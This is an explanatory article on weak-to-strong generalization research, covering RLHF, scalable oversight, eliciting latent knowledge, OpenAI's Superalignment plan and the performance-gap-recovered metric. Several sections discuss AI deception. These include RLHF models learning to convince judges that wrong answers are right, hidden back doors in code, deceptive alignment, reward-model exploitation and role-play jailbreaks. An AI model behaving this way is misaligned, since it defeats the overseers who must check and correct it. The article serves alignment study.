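# Weak-to-strong generalization: how OpenAI's Superalignment team made it a research paradigm, and what others did with it

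## How AI models were supervised in 2023, and the problem of supervising smarter ones

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels, performs better than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team's job was to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. It had no such systems to experiment on, so it used small language models as stand-ins for the human supervisors and large ones for the smarter AI. OpenAI released code with the paper, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment, altered it, tried to explain it mathematically, and debated how relevant it is to controlling AI smarter than people.

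In machine learning, supervising a model means providing the signal it learns from: a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", a sample answer to copy, or a judgment that one answer is better than another. In 2023, people provided most of that signal.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which engineers run a neural network over a very large body of text from the internet and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in the document. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and programming, but it continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as a web page might.

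Finetuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to bring out a particular behaviour. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) outlines the usual sequence of pretraining followed by finetuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards outputs that human labellers prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes RLHF in detail, explaining how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps.

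1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers finetuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
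3. The assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant so that its scores rose. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model of step one, since an assistant that chases the score too hard begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

For each pair of answers, the reward model is trained to minimise −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores therefore predicts how likely a labeller is to pick the higher-scoring answer. A lead of one point means a predicted chance of 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

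The reward model learns what labellers prefer. Its training data reflect whether an answer was true or a program worked only where a labeller noticed. Labellers also often disagree with each other. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers made the same choice about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. The method still worked very well for ordinary requests. Labellers preferred the finished assistant to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

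### When the labeller cannot check the work

All of this assumes that the labeller can tell a good answer from a bad one. To show how this assumption could fail, Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

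A labeller who still has to choose between two such programs can run them, look at the screen, sample a few files and read the assistant's summary of each. The labeller may well prefer a program with a hidden back door if its summary is more reassuring. That choice becomes training data for the reward model like any other, and the third step of RLHF then pushes the assistant towards code that looks good on a short inspection. Hiring more labellers would do little, because they would all tend to miss the same back door, and averaging their judgements cancels only errors that vary randomly between them.

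A milder form of this problem can already be measured. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The model had an advantage because the judges' time was limited, and with a few hours they might have caught many of the errors. Still, the experiment shows that a standard RLHF pipeline can make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right, even when nobody set out to build a deceptive model.

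In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's team called people who supervise models smarter than themselves "weak supervisors". Researchers had been thinking about this problem for some years, and the team drew on several earlier ideas.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

One response is to help the weak supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, even once they reach and pass human level. In one proposed method, debate, a model argues both for and against an answer and a human judge decides. In another family of methods, a second model criticises the first one's work, and humans train the critic too. A critic might point to the forty lines that contain the back door, so that the labeller has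 to read only those. Such help works only if checking an answer is easier than producing it, or if the task splits into pieces that a person can handle. Debate also rewards a model assigned to the wrong side for making the best possible case for a falsehood. When the paper came out, nobody had shown that debate works in practice.

Such methods are hard to test because people can't tell whether the oversight succeeded unless they can check the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training, and no access to doctors or medical literature, could get a language model to give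 only sound medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions, alone or while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. On specialised exam questions, the people alone and the model alone both scored 57%, and together they scored 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit, people alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and the two together 77%.

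These numbers are encouraging, but the study was very small. Each task had five participants, and the analysis excluded one of them for doing too well on the task. The study used an answer key in place of the experts. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real weak supervisor would not. Even the exam answers in which the pooled group had the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time.

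### Eliciting latent knowledge

Scalable oversight tries to improve the human's judgment. Another approach is to use information that the model may already contain and the human lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. The task is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

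The natural approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the model's representation of events into human language. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on easy cases, because people are right about those, but on hard cases the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so, even if it isn't.

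Label errors make the problem worse because training then favours the human simulator, which reproduces the labellers' mistakes, over the direct translator, which does not. Anyone who trains a capable model on a weak supervisor's labels has to consider this problem. It is a worst-case argument, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on the distinction between the two reporters with a method that trains a model under supervision of varying quality, in order to draw later on what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator.

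### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) sought to avoid human errors in labels by using no labels. Its first author, Collin Burns, was then at UC Berkeley and later led the Superalignment paper. The 2022 paper's method, contrast-consistent search, writes out a yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It feeds both versions to a language model and records the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing the text. It then looks for a direction in those activations that is consistent in the way truth is, so that if one answer is true, the other is false.

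That direction gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is true. The search minimises (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they must for a statement and its negation. A direction that always gave 50% to both would also make this term zero but would be useless, so the second term favours directions that put one of the two probabilities close to zero.

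Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a similar probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. A more telling test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the direction inside it stayed as accurate as before, so the model still held the information even though its output had changed.

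The method does not necessarily find knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula equally well. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether a review was positive dropped to chance, and many of the probes picked out the added word instead. When the prompts mentioned the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes found Alice's opinion, which is worryingly close to what a human simulator would do.

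Label-free methods have improved since. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own mutually consistent labels. Training on these labels matched training on the datasets' labels on three benchmarks, but the method cannot bring out a concept that is not already prominent in the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with distracting features, uneven mixes of true and false, or questions without a definite answer. They found no technique that reliably handled any of the three.

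### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over that period. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

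The plan was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at enormous scale. That first automated researcher would need aligning too, and Leike and Sutskever wrote that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because they depend on people being able to supervise. In December, Burns and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it was unclear how a superhuman model finetuned on human supervision would behave where people could not check it. This left open the possibility that a model could learn something better than its labels.

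OpenAI named two lines of work, scalable oversight and generalization, for getting training signals on tasks too hard for people to judge. Generalization meant studying how models extend human supervision to tasks that humans cannot supervise. A group within the team worked on generalization and wrote the December 2023 paper.

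## Why the Superalignment team chose small models supervising large ones, July to December 2023

Jan Leike did not at first want to rely on generalization. Leike (2023) proposed scalable oversight in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from that February. People could inspect only a fraction of what an AI did, so even this plan needed models to behave well on work that nobody had looked at. Leike told AXRP in July that the original idea was to make the inspected tasks a fair sample of all the tasks. He wanted to avoid depending on how models behave on tasks unlike those in their training, because neural networks often did badly there and researchers poorly understood why.

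Ilya Sutskever kept asking whether one could understand that behaviour after all. By late July the team had a generalization group, with Collin Burns leading the work. In its early experiments, the group split existing datasets into easy questions, which a small model got right, and hard ones, then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset. In an interview with 80,000 Hours some months before the paper came out, Leike described a further experiment, in which the small model would label many examples and the large model would train on those labels. His reason was that people supervising systems smarter than themselves will produce worse labels than the systems could.

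So the analogy was in place well before December. Leike later credited Burns with it, writing that he probably wouldn't have come up with the approach himself. In the paper, Burns and colleagues made training on the small model's labels the main experiment. They moved the split into easy and hard questions to an appendix, where they say it is unclear which setup is more relevant to the future problem.

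### Between theory and today's models

Burns presented the argument for the experiment in a talk on 9 December 2023, a few days before the paper appeared. He said most alignment research had followed one of two strategies. Theoretical work, such as the problem of the diamond in the vault, could address the difficulties of superhuman AI directly, but it had no experiments to show which ideas were wrong. Experimental work used current models and mostly left out problems that would appear only later. Burns wanted "the best of both worlds", an experiment that was possible in 2023 and already included one of the future difficulties.

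He chose to study the problem of a supervisor that is less capable than its student, which anyone could recreate at lower levels of capability with two existing models. The questions would be hard for the small model but not unusually hard for people, so the researchers could still grade the large model's answers.

Burns called a setup "analogous" if its results are qualitatively similar to those one would get with future systems. Nobody can check this in advance, so the case for any setup has to rest on an argument about which differences matter. Burns and colleagues claimed only to have removed one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem. They named others that remained, including that future models may imitate human errors more easily than current models imitate the errors of small models.

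### What a student might learn from flawed labels

There is reason for optimism because the student has already been pretrained. A model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also have some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach it anything new about code. The labels only have to indicate which of the things the model already knows it should report, which researchers call elicitation. Pavel Izmailov, the paper's second author, described the human role this way in a talk he gave with Burns at the OpenAI Forum, which OpenAI posted in February 2024. Burns added that he liked to think of the task as making the model honest, since a model that is deceiving someone should know it.

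The training gives reason to expect the opposite, because it rewards the student for matching the labels. Suppose a supervisor sorts statements into true and false and gets one in five wrong. A student that reports the truth will match 80% of the labels, while one that reports what the supervisor would say can match all of them, so the training objective favours imitation. Izmailov said at the Forum that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the student should end up reproducing the supervisor's predictions, with no gain over the supervisor. Any improvement therefore depends on whether the student learns the real task more easily than the supervisor's mistakes, at least within a limited amount of training.

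Leike described a version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator to 80,000 Hours. He said that people who train a model on their judgements of code want it to learn "Don't write bugs", but those judgements are equally consistent with "Don't write bugs that humans find".

Existing models gave mixed evidence about how well training generalizes. InstructGPT's finetuning data were almost entirely in English, yet the model also followed instructions in other languages (asked in German for a summary, it sometimes wrote one in English). That suggests it had learned something close to "do what the user asks". But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes, and users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike told AXRP that he didn't know why instruction-following generalized and refusal didn't, and he doubted that anyone did. Burns said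 he also had conflicting intuitions and found it extremely unclear what to expect when a weak model trained a strong one, which was a good reason to run the experiment.

### Practical advantages, and the alternatives

The experiment needs no human labellers, so it is cheap and quick to repeat. It works with any task that has an answer key and any two models of different ability, so a university group can run it on small ones. Burns told his audience that it felt more like ordinary machine learning research than any other direction in alignment he knew of. He also thought the question of whether a student can outperform its teacher was interesting even for people who did not care about alignment.

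Machine learning researchers had trained students on teachers' labels for years, though the student was usually not much more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the student was at least as capable, but those students started from random parameters and had access to correct labels. Much of the large literature on learning from noisy labels dealt with errors scattered uniformly over the data, which a student can average out. A small model's errors, however, depend on the question and follow patterns that the student may learn along with the task.

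The nearest alternative within alignment research was sandwiching. In the February talk, Leike called it a good but less general way to measure progress, because it works only where researchers have experts they can trust to grade the results. The small-model experiment also needs trustworthy answers for grading, but existing datasets can supply them because thousands of ordinary questions are too hard for the weak supervisor. Researchers don't have to find doctors or programmers to write the answers.

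OpenAI had also studied AI critiques, and Leike told 80,000 Hours that people who saw them found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. For tasks with no answer key, he favoured a randomised trial in which researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer and show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version. If evaluators catch more of the flaws when an AI assists them, the assistance helps. A member of the February audience objected that the evaluator might learn to spot signs of tampering without understanding what was wrong with the answer.

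Experiments with critiques and damaged answers measure how much help improves a person's judgement. The small-model experiment keeps the quality of supervision fixed and measures how far the student exceeds it. Burns told the Forum that the approaches were complementary, and that if scalable oversight got researchers two-thirds of the way, generalization might cover the rest. The small-model experiment replaces the human supervisor with a small model, whose mistakes may differ in kind from a person's. As one check, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label data for the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar.

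### The plan the experiment was meant to serve

An appendix to the paper places the work within the plan that Leike and Sutskever had announced in July. It has four steps:

1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine learning research, including alignment research, the goal is to align it well enough that it can do alignment research safely and productively.
2. To align it, researchers use the most scalable techniques they have. The candidates are RLHF, constitutional AI (in which a model gives feedback based on written principles), scalable oversight, adversarial training and weak-to-strong generalization.
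3. They check the result with red-teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave, and with interpretability, the study of its internal workings.
4. They then spend a large amount of computing power on having the model work out how to align much smarter systems, and repeat the process from there.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to step two. Burns and colleagues expected the first automated researcher to be better than people in some important respects, so RLHF alone would probably not be enough to align it. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans. He said people today might not need to know, because they only had to align the next generation, which he called GPT-N+1, well enough for it to help with the one after.

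At that point the weak supervisors would most likely be people. Someone at the Forum asked whether the idea was to align a small model first and then have it align a larger one. Burns said this was possible, but he expected humans to do better.

The paper lists four judgements that such supervisors might try to elicit: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a behaviour follows the user's instructions, and whether some code contains vulnerabilities or back doors. Ideally the resulting model would be reliable enough to serve as a reward model for training other systems. Failing that, researchers could use it as an oracle and question it by hand, which would put its judgements under much less optimisation pressure. A superhuman safety classifier could also monitor another model and detect dangerous behaviour too complicated for people to follow.

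### Six assumptions

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions behind this plan and say the list is incomplete. They do not think the assumptions are necessarily true, and they say researchers should test them, work to make them true, or prepare for them being false.

The first assumption is that base models are not deceptively aligned, meaning that they do not behave well in training as a way to pursue some other goal later. The team pictured a base model as highly intelligent but without long-term goals of its own, so that its abilities could safely be used to build an aligned system. If this is wrong, elicitation fails at the start, because a model with its own goals could answer correctly wherever it expected people to check and mislead them elsewhere. A high score on questions with known answers would not rule this out, since such a model would have reason to answer those questions accurately.

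The plan also assumes that the elicited concepts will remain reliable under optimisation, or that they won't need to. If a student's notion of safe code has gaps, a system trained against it will tend to exploit them, as assistants do with reward models, and produce dangerous code with a high safety score. Using the student only as an oracle reduces this risk. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post written shortly after the paper, Leike (2023) called robustness to optimisation an important question that the team had not yet studied.

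A third requirement is that the future model have some concept people care about, such as honesty, that is enough to build alignment on and that extends to new situations in a way people would endorse if they understood as much as the model does. The concept must also be prominent enough for weak labels to bring it out. Otherwise, training might produce something like the human simulator. Better training methods would not help if the model lacked such a concept.

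The team also assumed that AI would improve gradually enough for researchers to use somewhat superhuman models to finish solving the problem before superintelligence arrived. If capabilities jumped within weeks, people might have a well-aligned research assistant but no time to use it, so step four would fail even if step two had succeeded.

Another assumption is that moderately superhuman models are enough to solve alignment. For example, the paper suggests that the gap between supervisor and student might be at most four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods. In his post, Leike wrote that ordinary training on weak labels might cover one order of magnitude of this gap. Another one or two might be covered because evaluation is easier than generation, and scalable oversight or other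 techniques might cover the remaining one or two. Leike called the figure of four a rough educated guess, and put superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level.

He also gave a reason four might be too few. Models have very uneven skills (GPT-4 would beat anyone at trivia and lose to most educated people at arithmetic), so a model that is better than alignment researchers at every part of their job will probably be far better at many parts. If the gap is much wider, the supervisors' labels may contain too little information about the tasks that matter, and results from narrower gaps would be a poor guide.

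Finally, the plan assumes that aligning a research model well enough to avoid catastrophe does not require first settling hard philosophical questions about human values or how to combine the values of different people. If that is false, eliciting everything the model knows would not be enough. Even if the model accurately reported what each group of people wants and what each action would lead to, researchers would still not know what to train it to do.

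Experiments with small supervisors can provide some evidence about whether elicited concepts are robust, whether they come naturally to models, and how wide the gap between supervisor and student can be for supervision to work. They provide almost no evidence about the speed of AI progress or the need to resolve questions of value, and little about deception as long as the students are base models with no goals to hide.

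### Rules for studying a problem that has not arrived

In another appendix, the team described how it thought researchers should study a danger that does not exist yet. They should make their setups increasingly analogous to the future problem, list the remaining differences, and state the assumptions each result depends on, so that others can tell when it might no longer apply. They should also vary the setup to check whether the findings still hold. The team had started doing so by testing labels with other kinds of errors, and said it intended to do much more.

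In the appendix, the team also warned against techniques that work only on current models. One example is few-shot prompting, in which a user shows the model a few solved examples and lets it continue. This encourages the model to predict what a capable person would have written, which is of little use for questions that no person can answer. The team concentrated on finetuning because it rewards the model for giving the right answer, however the model came to know it. At Burns's talk, audience members asked whether it would be better to ignore the weak labels and simply prompt the large model. Burns conceded that prompting was competitive for the very largest models. He predicted that it would later stop working well, but didn't have time to defend that prediction.

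Burns and colleagues said that if nothing they found ever helped with current models, that would be a sign that they were on the wrong track. But they also thought empirical alignment research often makes the mistake of putting usefulness today ahead of resemblance to the future problem. One milestone would be to align GPT-4 on instruction-following using only GPT-3-level supervision and no human involvement. In 2025 Burns and Leike, by then working with Anthropic,-came close to this milestone by a different route with Wen and other colleagues. They trained a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5 using a method that needs no labels, and it outperformed a similarly trained assistant that had learned from human labels.

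The last rule is to update the setup as researchers learn what future models look like. The team was working with pretrained language models and planned to change the experiment if these stopped being the dominant paradigm, but it did not say how large a change would count. Most of its own tests used classification questions that the student answered in a single step, without writing out its reasoning, and Burns told the Forum that the team would work on extending this. The paper also mentions that future models may acquire important abilities through reinforcement learning, and that these could be harder to elicit than abilities that appeared in the pretraining data.

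## The experiment and its score, performance gap recovered

For each task, Burns and colleagues carry out three training runs and test each resulting model against the answer key.

1. They finetune the small model on correct answers to make the weak supervisor. Its test score is the weak performance. The supervisor then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They finetune the large model on those weak labels. This strong student never sees the answer key, and its test score is the weak-to-strong performance.
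3. They finetune a new copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its labels are right.

The small model learns from correct answers too, so its mistakes come mostly from its limited ability, not from errors in its training data. They resemble the mistakes a competent person makes on problems that are too hard for them.

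### The models and the tasks

The language models in the paper were all base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not among them. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small member of the GPT-4 family that is roughly comparable to GPT-2. Since the models differed mainly in scale, the team could vary how much stronger the student was than its supervisor without changing much else.

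The largest group of tasks was 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, science and the sentiment of tweets. The team turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. For a multiple-choice question, the model saw the question with one candidate answer and judged whether that answer was correct. The team kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, the team dropped examples at random until the two classes were even, so that guessing would score 50%.

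The team then split each dataset in half, keeping related examples (such as two questions about the same passage) together. The supervisor trained on one half and labelled the other. If it had labelled its own training examples, it could have repeated memorised answers, making the labels more accurate than those it could produce for new examples.

These were soft labels, meaning probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability q of being correct and the student gives it p, naive finetuning minimises the cross-entropy −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]. For any q, this is lowest when p equals q, so the student minimises its training loss by matching the supervisor's probabilities, including its uncertainty. A student that starts at 50% gets a strong push from a label of 95% and hardly any from a label of 55%.

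Students made two passes through their half of the data. A student may pick up more of the supervisor's mistakes as training goes on, so the stopping point affects the result. The team chose when to stop by measuring the student's agreement with weak labels on a separate validation set. Using the correct answers instead would have produced better students, but a real overseer wouldn't have them.

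The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model read the moves that led to a position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the test used 5,000 more. Each label gave only the supervisor's most likely move, not the probabilities. The models had already seen chess games in pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, but the moves in those games were not necessarily the best ones. Students made five passes through the puzzles, with no early stopping.

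The third task, reward modelling, was closest to the problem that motivated the work. It used the private comparisons between replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The team trained the supervisor on half of the comparisons. The supervisor then scored both replies in each of the other comparisons, and those scores were converted into a label giving the probability that the second reply was better. The team measured only the accuracy of the resulting reward models and did not use them to train an assistant.

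The ground truth in this task is the labellers' own choices, including their mistakes and disagreements, so even an excellent model would fall well short of 100% accuracy. A high score would show that a small model's labels can bring out a large model's knowledge of which reply people prefer, which may not be the better one.

Outsiders could not repeat these experiments exactly because they had neither the base models nor the ChatGPT data. The paper lists the 22 language datasets but replaces their names with numbers in the plots for confidentiality, so readers cannot match results to datasets.

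### Working out the score

Accuracies on such different tasks are hard to compare. Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and close to zero on a chess puzzle. Burns and colleagues therefore combine the three test scores into one number, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

PGR is the fraction of the performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes. A student that performs as well as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. The score is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports negative values in some cases where the supervisor labeled data unlike its training data.

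A small image experiment in the paper's appendix shows the arithmetic. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students were two newer vision models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses unlabelled images. The team left these models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on each, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal representation of an image as its input. The team used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

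| Student model | Supervisor (AlexNet) | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 (larger) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The smaller student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. The larger one gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3, or 41.5%. The larger student was 3.5 points more accurate but had a lower PGR because it could have done much better with correct labels. It would have needed an accuracy of about 67.2% to match the smaller student's PGR.

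The larger student is the better choice for classifying photographs because it is more accurate. But the Superalignment team cared more about how much of a model's ability goes unused under weak supervision, and the larger student did worse by that measure. PGR can therefore fall as students grow even while their accuracy rises, so both are worth checking.

The team ran this experiment because its language models' pretraining text might have included similar questions with answers. The DINO models were pretrained without class labels, so the result shows that weak labels can also bring out knowledge a model acquired without any examples of the task. However, this was one small test on one kind of data.

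### Limits of the score

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, the student 81% and the ceiling 82% on a test of 1,000 questions. The PGR is 50%. Ten more correct answers from the student would raise it to 100%, and ten fewer would lower it to zero. Random sampling of questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than enough to cause such a swing. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling 90%, ten questions would move the PGR by only about three points.

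*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a narrow gap on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling 12.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%, and the paper treats PGR as invalid there. A student that scored 90% on HellaSwag would beat both but have a PGR of minus 200%.

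The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with public models. It set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them, and it left some extremely low PGRs off a plot. Burns and colleagues summarise their language results with the median across datasets, which limits the effect of such extremes.

The score also depends on how well the researchers train the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues say that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", but in practice it comes from one training run on a limited number of examples. If better training had raised the larger DINO model's ceiling from 74.9% to 80%, its student's PGR would have dropped from 41.5% to about 32% with no change in the student. Training the ceiling model carelessly would therefore make weak supervision look better than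 it is. When the team added a training step that improved reward models regardless of which labels they were trained on, it gave the ceiling model the same step before comparing.

A student can even pass the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on weak labels with a method called ANCHOR were on average 0.11 percentage points more accurate than the ceiling on the kind of data they were trained on. It gives the distance to the ceiling in points, which avoids dividing by a small number.

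Researchers also define the weak score differently. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the score of a small chat model that was not finetuned for the task. A lower weak score leaves more room for improvement, so PGRs from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable. Even within one paper, a better supervisor raises the weak score and can lower the PGR of a student that has improved. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) gives the PGR formula but relies on test accuracy, because differences in PGR between its weak supervisors were uninformative.

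Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right and two students each get 80. One student might keep all 70 correct answers and fix ten mistakes, while the other fixes 25 mistakes and makes 15 new ones. Their PGRs are identical. If the questions were about whether code is safe, a student might fix many harmless mistakes and still miss every back door that the supervisor missed. For an overseer, those misses would be much worse than the same number of scattered errors.

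*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that accuracies alone can look puzzling. A student that starts at 60% might learn from a teacher at 70% and end up at 75%. This makes more sense if the teacher and student have different knowledge, which researchers can find out only by comparing their answers question by question.

PGR ignores the student's accuracy before finetuning, which may be the formula's most serious omission. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 60%. If the large model would have scored 75% without finetuning, training on the weak labels made it worse. Burns and colleagues found that in chess, students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without finetuning.

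Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use a different starting point for this reason. In their experiments, a large model with no finetuning did far better than a smaller model that had been trained on the task. They study models trained on correct answers to easy questions and tested on hard ones, and define supervision gap recovered (SGR):

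SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard questions, one after training on easy questions, one after training on hard questions, and one after no training. If we replace the model trained on easy questions with the weakly supervised student, the invented scores above give (72 − 75) / (80 − 75), or minus 60%, and the negative sign now shows that the training did harm.

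PGR also omits a comparison with a large model trained directly on the available correct labels. The experiment uses half of its correct labels to train the small model, although the large one might have learned more from them. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an "outperforming ratio", the excess error of the large model trained directly on the correct labels divided by the excess error of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below one, training the large model directly, without a supervisor, would have worked better and used less computing power.

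Finally, calculating PGR requires the ground truth, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge would not be available for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can use PGR to help choose a method on tasks with known answers, but an overseer of a superhuman model could not use it to check whether the method had worked. EleutherAI concluded that even if a model generalizes as hoped, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

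The answer key can also affect which methods researchers choose. Burns and colleagues repeatedly tested students against it while developing their methods, and a method chosen this way may be partly fitted to those tests. To limit this risk, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. The same risk arises whenever researchers optimize for PGR, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it had AI agents try to raise it.

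## What the December 2023 paper found

Burns and colleagues found that a large model trained on a small model's labels did better than the small model in almost every pairing they tried, even with naive finetuning. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

### Naive finetuning on the three tasks

Students did best on the language tasks. The median PGR across the 22 datasets was above 20% even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more computing power than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is more important for the future problem, because models will keep growing while their human supervisors stay as they are.

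At the OpenAI Forum, Izmailov gave an example in which the GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4, trained on correct answers, scored about 90%. A student that recovered half of that gap would score 76%, and one that recovered a quarter would score 69%. In the paper's introduction, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. In the detailed results, they give a median of about 25% for the largest student under the smallest supervisor. The smallest supervisor may have been weaker than the GPT-2-level one, but they don't explain the difference.

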